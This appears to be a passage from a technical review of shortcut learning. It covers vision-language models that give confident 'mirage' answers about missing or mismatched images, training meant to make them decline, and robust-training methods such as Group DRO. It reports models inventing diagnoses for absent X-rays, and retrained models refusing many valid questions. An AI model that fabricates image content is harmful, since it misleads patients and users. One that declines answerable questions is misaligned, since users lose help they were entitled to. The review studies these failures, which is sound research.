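Prompt wording had a large effect. A common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the mirage rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. The companies' consumer apps produced fewer mirages than direct access to the models, but adding a line that said the message had one attachment removed that advantage. Asadi and colleagues used such a line when they asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to diagnose each of five kinds of absent medical image. Diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, were much more common in its answers than normal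 findings. Because of the false line, this test is closer to a case where software indicates that an image is attached but fails to deliver it than to one where a user forgets to attach a file.

### Benchmark scores without images

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six image and video benchmarks, with and without the images or videos. They divided the accuracy without visuals by the accuracy with them and called the result the mirage score. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Averaged across models, the scores for each benchmark ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks near the top.

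Unlike the measure that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used for inference items, this ratio does not account for chance. If a model scores 40% without the image and 50% with it, the ratio is 80%. But guessing among four options scores 25%, so the model keeps only 15 of its 25 points above chance, or 60%. The distortion is larger for yes-or-no questions, where guessing scores 50%. The test from VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark, consisted entirely of such questions. Scores of 60% without the image and 75% with it would also give a ratio of 80%, but the model would keep only 40% of its performance above chance.

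The correction makes a clear difference on MedXpertQA, a medical benchmark with five options per question. Asadi and colleagues report how many of its 2,000 questions three of the models answered correctly without images:

| MedXpertQA | Without images | With images | Ratio | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
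| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |

Without the images, all three models still did much better than guessing, so the central finding holds after the correction. But Gemini 3 Pro gained 39.9 points from the images, more than it scored without them. This conflicts with the paper's statement that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from images for every model and benchmark, unless the counts come from a separate run.

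*Mirage* describes an experiment with ReXVQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 of the benchmark's public questions and answers, with the images removed. On held-out test questions, the model beat every frontier model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its written explanations sometimes looked just like those of models that had seen the X-rays.

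The text-only model had an unusual advantage because it had trained on a large set of questions from the same source. Its success shows that ReXVQA's questions and answer options contain strong cues to the right answer, as the hypotheses in SNLI did. This shortcut is entirely in the text, unlike the hospital marks that X-ray classifiers could use, which were in the images. The result provides little evidence about how radiologists or other models read X-rays.

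### Telling the model to guess

To find questions that can be answered from the text alone, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without saying so. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks they tried when it was told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, a collection of college-level problems, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects, better in 5 and equally well in 2.

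Asadi and colleagues suggest that when a model treats an image as present, it picks up hidden patterns that it doesn't use when guessing. The result doesn't establish this, because the added instruction also asked for a written reason and may have changed the model's approach in other ways. Whatever the explanation, benchmark designers who test models by telling them to guess can miss questions the models are able to answer from the text.

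To filter out such questions, Asadi and colleagues proposed B-Clean, which removes every question that at least one of the models under comparison answers correctly without the image. With three models, it removed 74% to 77% of the questions in three benchmarks. But some of those answers were lucky. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions:

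$$1 - 0.8^3 = 0.488$$

The problem gets worse with more models. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) applied the rule with five models to 2,280 multiple-choice questions. The rule flagged 61.0% of them, whereas random guessing would have flagged 69.9%. For open-ended questions, where lucky guesses are rare, it flagged 17.5%.

### Whether models ignore images they receive

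A question that a model can answer from text alone is a flaw in a test of vision, but it doesn't show that the model ignores an image when it has one. Someone who can guess a diagnosis from a patient's history may still examine the X-ray and change their mind. Asadi and colleagues accept this and do not claim that models never use images. In their own results, images doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score on MedXpertQA, which shows that models do use them.

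Images help much more on some tasks than on others. Ahmed and colleagues tested five models with and without images in ten domains. Adding images raised average accuracy from 12% to 89% on questions about scanned documents, but only from 41% to 43% on MedXpertQA. Their set-up cut off long answers, which may partly explain the small gain on MedXpertQA, since the models in *Mirage* gained 17 to 40 points on that benchmark.

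In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for mirages when the image was present. They labelled a response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and not mirage-like if it declined to answer without the image. They trained simple classifiers to predict the label from the internal activations of two open models, using matched pairs of reworded questions about the same image. On a separate test set with equal numbers of both labels, classifiers that used one layer's main activations were 57% to 75% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

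The label is a weak stand-in for ignoring the image. If a question suggests pneumonia and the X-ray really shows it, a model that examines the X-ray carefully will give the same answer as one that guesses. Ben-Levi and colleagues also propose that mirages come in two kinds, one based only on the text and one based on a false picture that the model constructs internally. To support this, they measured how much the question raises the probability of the right answer $a^*$ compared with the bare prompt "What is the answer?":

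$$\log p(a^* \mid \text{question}) - \log p(a^* \mid \text{bare prompt})$$

This measure averaged 1.20 for one model on MMMU-Pro but −0.41 on VQA-RAD, so they argue that the text cannot explain the VQA-RAD mirages. But the measure would also be negative if the text pushed the model towards a wrong answer, even without an internal picture. They present the two kinds as a hypothesis and call their evidence correlational.

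Keeping the question and changing the image is a more direct test. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, paired questions with the right image, a different image from the same domain, an image from another domain, or a black image. Their mirage rate is the share of all inputs on which a model wrongly gives an answer. Since a quarter of the inputs have the right image, it can't exceed 75%, and their 14 models scored between 57.3% and 75.0%. Dividing by 0.75 gives the share of unsuitable images that the models accepted:

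| | Ordinary question | Asked to classify the image first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | nearly 100% | 79% |

The stronger models could often detect the mismatch, but they usually did not act on it unless prompted to. Part of the difference comes from the scoring. For ordinary questions, a judge checked only whether the response expressed uncertainty, so a confident and accurate description of the wrong image counted as a mirage. In the other condition, the researchers used the model's own classification.

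Miah and colleagues also built a separate detector that uses CLIP to compare the question with parts of the image and blocks the answer if they do not match. It let through 10% of the unsuitable images. But in ReXVQA, where a mix-up between patients would be most dangerous, its score distinguished the right chest X-ray from another no better than chance.

### Why ordinary training allows mirages

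Ahmed and colleagues trace the problem to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. For an image $V$, a question $Q$ and an answer $A$, the usual loss is the average of $-\log p(A \mid Q, V)$, which is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability. The best possible model that uses the image reaches a loss of $H(A \mid Q, V)$, the uncertainty about the answer that remains after seeing both the image and the question. The best model that ignores the image reaches $H(A \mid Q)$. The difference is the information that the image adds once the question is known:

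$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

If the image always determines the answer to a yes-or-no question, and "yes" and "no" are equally common, ignoring the image adds 1 bit to the model's average loss per question. If "yes" is right 95% of the time, ignoring the image adds only 0.29 bits, so training does much less to make the model use it. The balanced pairs of Goyal and colleagues increase this added loss by making the answer harder to predict from the question.

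A model could still reduce its loss slightly by using the image. Ahmed and colleagues argue that training may not achieve this improvement because the language part of the model starts out well trained and leaves little error for the visual part to correct, an effect known as gradient starvation.

Ahmed and colleagues give another reason for mirages, which applies even to models that use images well. Ordinary training data always include the right image, so no training example penalises a confident answer to a blank or mismatched one. They suppose that the model then answers as if it had the image that the question makes most likely. That is an assumption, but one of their experiments supports the broader claim that the lack of such examples contributes to mirages. Further training on questions with the right images raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, on such questions from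 49.0% to 56.2%, but also raised its mirage rate on blank and wrong images from 44.7% to 96.4%.

### Training models to decline

The remedy that Ahmed and colleagues propose, called TIDE, has two stages:

1. **Matching images to questions.** The model receives a question and five candidate sets of images, one of them correct. Training makes the internal representation of the correct images more similar to that of the question than the others are. It changes only the layers that pass image features to the language model, and uses no answers.
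2. **Learning when to decline.** Each of 3,000 questions appears four times: with the right image, a blank image, a wrong image from the same domain and a wrong image from another domain. The target is the correct answer for the right image and a refusal for the other three. This stage trains small added components in the language model.

Ahmed and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 other questions, each with the same four kinds of image. Their mirage rate covers only the blank and wrong images. The judge also received a caption of the image, so a response that correctly described a wrong image did not count as a mirage. Across 15 training runs on ten models, the rate ranged from 45.0% to 88.2% before training and from 2.9% to 18.1% after. Compared with human labels, the judge counted too many mirages, so the true rates are probably lower both before and after training.

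The averages for four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B show where the method worked and what it cost:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mirages on blank images | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Mirages on wrong images from another domain | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Mirages on wrong images from the same domain | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Failures to answer with the right image | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The share of questions left unanswered when the right image was provided ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four runs, and it tended to be higher in runs with fewer mirages. The lowest mirage rate overall, 2.9%, came from a run of InternVL3-8B that left 44.3% of the questions unanswered even with the right image. Its accuracy with the right image fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. The lowest mirage rate is therefore partly the result of a model declining to answer too often.

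Ahmed and colleagues prove a theorem about a contrast that differs from the one in their matching stage. For each candidate image $v$, the theorem's contrast uses the amount by which the image raises the log-probability of the correct answer:

$$\log p(a \mid q, v) - \log p(a \mid q, \text{no image})$$

Training then rewards the model for scoring the correct image higher than the others. A model that ignores images gives all $K$ candidates the same score, so its contrastive loss is always $\log K$. If images carry any information about the answers, a model that uses them can achieve a lower contrastive loss, so no model that ignores images can be optimal once this loss is added to the ordinary one.

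The matching stage compares images with questions and never uses the answer, so the theorem does not apply to it. When the researchers trained the theorem's contrast as a side experiment, the mirage rate stayed close to its original level. The matching stage alone did not reduce mirages either, and on Qwen2.5-VL-7B it raised the rate from 45.0% to 72.6%.

The examples with refusals did most of the work. Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different sets of examples without the matching stage and tested it on 500 development questions:

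| Training examples | Mirage rate | Failures to answer with the right image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Right images only | 96.4% | 0.0% |
| Right and blank images | 61.1% | 0.0% |
| Right images, plus refusals of unanswerable text questions | 77.3% | 0.4% |
| All four kinds of image | 6.1% | 22.2% |

Adding only blank images to the training data eliminated mirages on blank images, but the model still accepted 91.6% of wrong images. Teaching it to refuse unanswerable questions did not help much either. The model needed training on the same questions paired with unsuitable images, and random wrong images worked about as well as those selected by domain.

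A filter can block mirages without retraining the model. One filter that used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, matched TIDE's 6.0% mirage rate on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and wrongly blocked slightly fewer valid images. But the filtered model answered 38.4% of the valid questions correctly, compared with 45.4% for the retrained model.

The training also reduced the mirage rate on MMStar, a benchmark not used in training, from 38.0% to 5.2%, while accuracy hardly changed. On HallusionBench, which uses paired questions to test whether answers depend on what an image shows, accuracy was 56.2% before training and 56.7% after, a difference within sampling error. The model had learned to decline unsuitable images, but it did not get measurably better at reading suitable ones.

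## Training against shortcuts, and whether larger models need it, 2019 to 2026

The training that reduced mirages included cases where answering from the question alone was wrong. Most methods for training image classifiers against shortcuts use the same idea, and give more influence to pictures on which the shortcut fails. Researchers usually compare these methods on two datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, list the number of training images in each group:

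| Waterbirds | Images | CelebA | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | Woman, not blond | 71,629 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | Man, not blond | 66,874 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | Woman, blond | 22,880 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | Man, blond | 1,387 |

To make Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues placed 95% of each type of bird on its usual background in the training set. In the test set, half of each type is on water and half on land.

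In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the task is to decide whether a person's hair is blond, and gender is the spurious feature. In the training data, 94% of blond people are women. But most of the women aren't blond, so a rule that used only gender would do best by answering "not blond" for everyone. Gender helps in combination with the hair. Since 98% of the men are not blond, a network unsure about a man's hair will usually be right if it answers "not blond".

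### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all pictures. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set, so errors on them barely affect the average. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced for large neural networks in 2019, minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

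Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, $\ell$ is the loss on one picture, and $P_g$ is the distribution of pictures in group $g$. The procedure needs a group label for every training picture, such as "waterbird on land":

1. Give each group a weight $q_g$, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. Pick a group at random and draw a picture from it.
3. Multiply that group's weight by $e^{\eta \ell}$, where $\eta$ is a small constant, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again. A group with a high loss therefore gains weight.
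4. Update the network on the picture, in proportion to the group's weight.
5. Repeat from step 2.

With standard settings, Group DRO did no better than ordinary training on CelebA, and worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with both. The network was large enough to memorise the training set, so its loss was close to zero in every group and weighting the groups differently had almost no effect. Sagawa and colleagues then added a strong penalty on large parameter values, which prevented memorisation, so the network had to get some training pictures wrong. With ordinary training, these errors fell on the small groups, and worst-group accuracy was 37.8%, compared with 86.7% for Group DRO.

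A model's accuracy on small groups also tends to be lower on new pictures than on training pictures. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

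After a wider search for good settings, the worst-group accuracies were:

| | Ordinary training | Equal sampling from each group | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On the two image datasets, rebalancing the data by equal sampling accounted for more than 85% of the gain. On MultiNLI, where the spurious feature is the presence of negation words, equal sampling made the worst group slightly worse and only Group DRO helped. The gains came with a drop in average accuracy, from 97.0% to 93.5% on Waterbirds.

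The group labels don't have to be exact. In another CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with one for wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups.

### Looking for features that work the same way everywhere

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed a method that uses a different kind of label in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). It needs training data from several environments, such as different hospitals, but nobody has to name the spurious feature. The network has two parts, a representation $\Phi$ that extracts features and a classifier $w$ that uses them. With $R^e$ the average loss in environment $e$, the objective is

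$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } e$$

The condition requires the same classifier to be the best possible one in every environment.

Suppose that cows and camels are equally common in photographs from two countries, and that the background matches the animal in 90% of the pictures from one country and 80% from the other. A classifier that sees only the background should give odds of 9 to 1 in the first country and 4 to 1 in the second, so no single classifier of this kind is best in both. Suppose also that the pictures are blurred, and that the animal's outline indicates the right class 75% of the time in both countries. A classifier that sees only the outline should give odds of 3 to 1 in both, which meets invariant risk minimisation's requirement that the same classifier be best in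 each country. The method would therefore choose the outline, even though the background is more accurate in both countries.

This problem is usually too hard to solve exactly, so in practice training adds a penalty when the classifier is not the best one for an environment. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) explains that the original guarantee of success in new environments covers linear models and requires sufficiently diverse training environments. The method also can't detect a shortcut that is equally reliable in all the training environments.

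Waterbirds has no ready-made environments, because the background matches the bird in about 95% of pictures throughout the training set. In 2021, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel therefore developed a way to infer environments. Their method searches for the division of the training data that most violates the invariance condition, then trains a robust model on the resulting parts. Garg and colleagues list the method's worst-group accuracy as 87.3% on Waterbirds and 81.3% on CelebA.

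### Training twice

A simpler way to find the pictures on which a shortcut fails is to see which ones an ordinary network gets wrong. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed this procedure:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but stop before it can memorise the training set.
2. Collect the training pictures that it misclassifies. These form the error set $E$.
3. Train another network in which each picture in $E$ counts $\lambda$ times:

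$$\min_\theta\;\; \lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell(\theta; x, y) + \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds, with $\lambda = 100$, and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA, with $\lambda = 50$.

The error set for Waterbirds contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. But about half of the set were waterbirds on water, where the background points to the right answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network often got these wrong because only 23% of the training pictures show waterbirds. When they removed this group from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%. Part of the method's benefit therefore comes from correcting for a rare class rather than a shortcut.

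Just Train Twice needs group labels for the validation set, the data held back for choosing settings such as when to stop the first network, but not for the training set. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, lower than ordinary training achieved with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy. With only 119 labelled validation pictures, however, the method still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds, though with about 60 it fell to 76.0%.

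### Retraining only the last layer

A network that misclassifies waterbirds on land may not know what a waterbird looks like, or it may know but give more weight to the background. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, distinguished these explanations by replacing the background with plain grey in the test pictures. They did this for networks whose training data linked birds and backgrounds to different degrees:

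| Training pictures with the usual background | Worst-group accuracy, normal background | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds recognised birds on grey almost as well as the network trained on balanced data. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the score for each class was roughly the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. Suppose a waterbird adds 2 to the "waterbird" score and a forest subtracts 3. The total is −1, so the network classifies the image as "landbird". On a grey background, the score depends only on the bird, so the network classifies it correctly.

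If the right features are already there, it should be enough to change how the network combines them:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way and freeze everything except its last layer.
2. Collect a small set $B$ of pictures that were not used in training, with equal numbers from each group.
3. Fit a new last layer on this set by logistic regression. With $z(x)$ the features that the frozen layers compute and labels $y = \pm 1$, it minimises the following sum, plus a penalty on large weights:

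$$\sum_{(x,y)\in B} \log\big(1 + e^{-y\, w^\top z(x)}\big)$$

Garg and colleagues list worst-group accuracies of 92.1% on Waterbirds and 86.9% on CelebA for this method, compared with 63.3% and 40.3% for ordinary training. The method's average accuracy on Waterbirds was 96.7%, compared with 97.3% for ordinary training.

These results imply that the network had often encoded the core feature but gave it too little weight. Hermann and colleagues had likewise found that AlexNet encoded more about shape than its answers reflected. But the Waterbirds networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have learned to recognise birds before they saw the skewed data.

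Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also tested networks without earlier training. Each picture had a 0 or a 1 in the top half and an image that was harder to recognise in the bottom half, and the bottom image determined the label. When the digit matched the label in every training picture, the networks relied on it completely and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. With a new last layer, they could still classify the bottom image accurately when it showed other digits or clothes, but they were less accurate with cars and trucks. When the digit matched the label in only 99% of the training pictures, a new last layer worked well for the vehicles too. A network can therefore fail to learn a difficult core feature properly if the shortcut never fails in training, but a few exceptions can be enough to prevent this.

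### What the benchmark scores hide

Garg and colleagues compare methods by the group labels they need:

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 63.3% | 40.3% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation | 92.1% | 86.9% |
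| ExMap | None | 92.5% | 84.4% |
| Neural classification trees | None | 88.0% | 86.1% |

ExMap groups heatmaps by similarity, much as SpRAy does, and uses the clusters in place of group labels when it retrains the last layer. Garg and colleagues propose neural classification trees, which separate the pictures a briefly trained network gets right from those it gets wrong and give each set its own outputs.

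These two methods perform nearly as well as those that use group labels, but their results on Waterbirds may overstate how well they would work in practice. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in the validation set as well as in the test set. A developer who did not know about the shortcut would probably have a validation set as skewed as the training set, and would find it harder to choose good settings.

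Progress on these datasets has been small since 2019. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, penalise a network when its last layer relies on differences between backgrounds within the same class. They use group labels and report 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for Group DRO six years earlier. They also list Group DRO at 78.6% on Waterbirds, a score from a benchmark with a different set-up. This gap of about 13 points for the same method is larger than most of the differences between leading methods.

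Some of the remaining errors on Waterbirds come from wrong labels. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, point out that three species labelled as waterbirds are landbirds. Correcting the labels raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 94.1%, cutting its worst-group error by more than a third. A gain of a point or two on the original dataset may therefore come from fitting the wrong labels better.

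Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had helped develop invariant risk minimisation, questioned the benefit of specialised methods more broadly in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). Their benchmark, DomainBed, trains models on data from several sources and tests them on a new one. Carefully tuned ordinary training matched most of the specialised methods. This is a strong reason to distrust comparisons with a poorly tuned baseline, but it doesn't explain the gains on Waterbirds and CelebA. DomainBed measures average accuracy on the new source, where a small group has little influence. Sagawa and colleagues also tuned ordinary training for the worst group, and it still scored about 28 points below Group DRO on Waterbirds.

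A more serious limitation is that a high score for a group may not carry over to other members of that group. Jo and colleagues changed CelebA so that the blond men in the training set had no glasses and those in the test set all did. Worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% on the original dataset to 59.8% for group DRO, and from 80.7% to 50.3% for a version of last-layer retraining. Jo and colleagues do not report results for a network trained on pictures of blond men with glasses, so some of the fall could be because such pictures are harder to classify.

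Their remedy extends Group DRO by training on the most harmful small change to each picture's internal features:

$$\min_\theta \max_g\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\Big[\max_{\lVert z' - z(x)\rVert \le \epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}} \ell(\theta; z', y)\Big]$$

The permitted change is larger for small groups because a few pictures are less likely to represent the whole group. This raised worst-group accuracy on the altered dataset to 72.1%, well above Group DRO's score but still far below the usual scores on CelebA.

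### Removing one shortcut and strengthening another

Waterbirds and CelebA each have one labelled spurious feature, but ordinary photographs can contain several. Li, Evtimov and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset to study this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023). The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickups. Each picture has two spurious features, the background and an added object such as a traffic light or a cow. Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut could increase its reliance on the other.

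For example, suppose the background and the added object each match the car in 95% of training pictures, independently of each other. A developer who knows only about the background divides the pictures into four groups, by car and background, and trains with Group DRO. The background no longer helps in the worst group. But the object still matches the car 95% of the time within every group, so a model that used only the object would have a measured worst-group accuracy of 95%, even though it would misclassify every picture where the object doesn't match the car.

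A full test needs eight groups, one for each combination of car, background and object. Each additional two-valued feature doubles the number of groups, so labelling them all soon becomes impractical.

### Whether larger models avoid the problem

If larger models learned to ignore spurious features without special training, these methods would matter less. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, July 2026) tested 194 public models similar in type to CLIP, with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters. All the tests were zero-shot, so the models had no training on the task. Each model compared a picture with written descriptions, such as "a photo of a pickup car", and chose the class with the closest match.

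The table shows rank correlations across the models, where 1 means that the model with more parameters or data always does better and 0 means no consistent relationship:

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were usually better at ordinary recognition and often better on the worst group in CelebA, but size barely predicted worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Overall accuracy was also a poor predictor there, as three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%.

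Larger models tend to differ from smaller ones in other ways, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. On average, the larger model scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars. But the UrbanCars score rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13, and many models appear in more than one comparison, so the average doesn't establish that size is harmful. In one series of three SigLIP2 models, the UrbanCars score fell from 82.4% to 34.4% and then rose to 50.4% as size increased.

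Some of this variation may come from the written descriptions. If the descriptions of urban cars match most pictures slightly better than the descriptions of country cars do, a model will misclassify many country cars even if it ignores the background. When the researchers repeated the test with 80 different phrasings, the correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose to 0.19, still well below the correlation of 0.49 for the amount of training data.

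A breakdown by group offers a possible explanation. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when the background and the object both matched the car, but 0.16 when both conflicted with it. Larger models seem to gain most when the surroundings match the car, which raises average accuracy more than worst-group accuracy.

The quality of the training data may matter more than model size, but the evidence is mixed. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a carefully filtered collection, averaged 78.7% on the worst group in UrbanCars, while those trained on unfiltered CommonCrawl data of similar size averaged 54.1%. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this 25-point gap to curation alone. But the averages cover different models, and models trained on MetaCLIP2, another curated collection of similar size, averaged only 49.7%.

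DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B make a closer comparison, because DataComp-1B is a filtered version of the same source data. Models trained on either dataset averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, but on CelebA the filtered data led to 81.1%, against 52.7% for the unfiltered data. Curation can therefore help a great deal with one shortcut and not at all with others, perhaps because removing poor captions doesn't necessarily change which objects and backgrounds occur together.

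The best model on CelebA reached 89.2% on the worst group without training on the dataset, about the same as Group DRO. It could not have learned that correlation from CelebA's skewed training set. But its web training data had other correlations, which a test built around older classifiers could miss.

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024), Wang, Lin and colleagues introduced CounterAnimal, a set of animal photographs for testing whether CLIP models rely on backgrounds. For each animal, they chose two backgrounds, one of which made a CLIP model much less accurate than the other. Other CLIP models also did worse on the harder backgrounds, while networks trained on ImageNet were much less affected. That comparison favours the ImageNet networks, because the researchers chose the backgrounds for their effect on CLIP.

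On CounterAnimal, both larger models and better training data reduced the problem. This matches the CelebA result more closely than the UrbanCars one. Like CelebA, CounterAnimal varies a single spurious feature, in its case the background. Together, the studies suggest that model size helps when one cue is misleading but is much less dependable when several are.

These results don't settle the question for frontier models, which can be far larger than 3.6 billion parameters and are trained much more after they learn to match images with text. Background shortcuts persist in somewhat larger models that answer questions in words. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied three such models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and found that they sometimes reported absent objects that usually appear in that kind of scene. One version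 of its remedy trains a model to keep answering correctly when a picture shows the object without its usual surroundings, and to be less likely to report the object when only the surroundings are present. This reduced false reports of objects in most tests.

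## Why gradient training favours shortcuts, 2020 to 2026

Every picture in the Waterbirds dataset shows the bird, yet networks trained in the ordinary way misclassify more than a third of the waterbirds pictured on land. Researchers have mostly studied why this happens using artificial data, where they can control how useful each feature is.

Shortcut use is easiest to explain when the core feature is imperfect, because a spurious feature such as the background can correct some of its errors. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off in which relying on the spurious feature can improve performance on data from the training distribution. It is harder to explain why networks use a spurious feature when the core feature would have been enough.

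### Simple features displace complex ones

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight cuts it takes to separate the classes using that feature. If one class has positive values and the other negative, one cut is enough. If the classes alternate in five bands, it takes four. The researchers trained networks on data with one simple feature and many banded ones. Each feature predicted the label perfectly.

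The networks used only the simple feature, even when there were 249 banded features. Shuffling the simple feature's values among the examples reduced accuracy to chance, but shuffling all the banded features at once had no effect. The networks could still learn the banded features, and reached 100% accuracy with them when the simple one was missing.

The first step of training may explain why networks favour simple inputs. When a network starts from small random weights, the first update to an input's weight is roughly proportional to the average of label times input. This average is 1 for a simple input that equals the label. It is 0 for a banded input, which is 0 in one class and either +1 or −1 with equal chance in the other, because the positive and negative values cancel. Shah and colleagues proved that, on data like this, a network with one hidden layer gives the simple input a weight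 roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the banded one, where $d$ is the number of inputs.

The preference can reduce accuracy even on i.i.d. test data. In another experiment, the simple feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each banded feature still predicted it perfectly. The networks relied on the simple feature anyway and scored about 95% on new data.

Shah and colleagues also placed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. Four kinds of network used the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

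The claim that backgrounds and textures in photographs are simple in this sense is only a hypothesis, because nobody can count the cuts they need. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier work used partly artificial datasets because it lacked a general definition of a feature. They define one for networks with a single hidden layer.

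### Gradient starvation

Simplicity helps explain which feature a network learns first, but not why it fails to learn the others afterwards. Part of the answer lies in the loss. With labels $y = \pm 1$ and network output $f(x)$, the margin $m = y f(x)$ is positive when the answer is right. The logistic loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$, and it weights each example's gradient by

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}$$

Under logistic loss, an example's weight in the gradient is 0.5 at the start of training, when the margin is zero, and 0.018 at a margin of 4. Once a network uses the grass in a picture to classify a cow with a margin of 4, that picture provides only about one twenty-eighth of its original signal for learning the cow's shape.

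Exceptions preserve some of the training signal for learning the animal's shape. Suppose that 5 of every 100 pictures show the animal on the wrong background and that the network uses only the background. Its margin stops growing at $\ln 19 \approx 2.9$, where the gradients from the ordinary pictures and the exceptions cancel. Each of the 95 ordinary pictures then has a weight of 0.05, and each of the 5 exceptions has a weight of 0.95. All 100 pictures still contribute to learning the shape, but their total weight is 9.5, down from 50 at the start. With one exception in 100, the total would be about 2, and with none it would keep falling towards zero.

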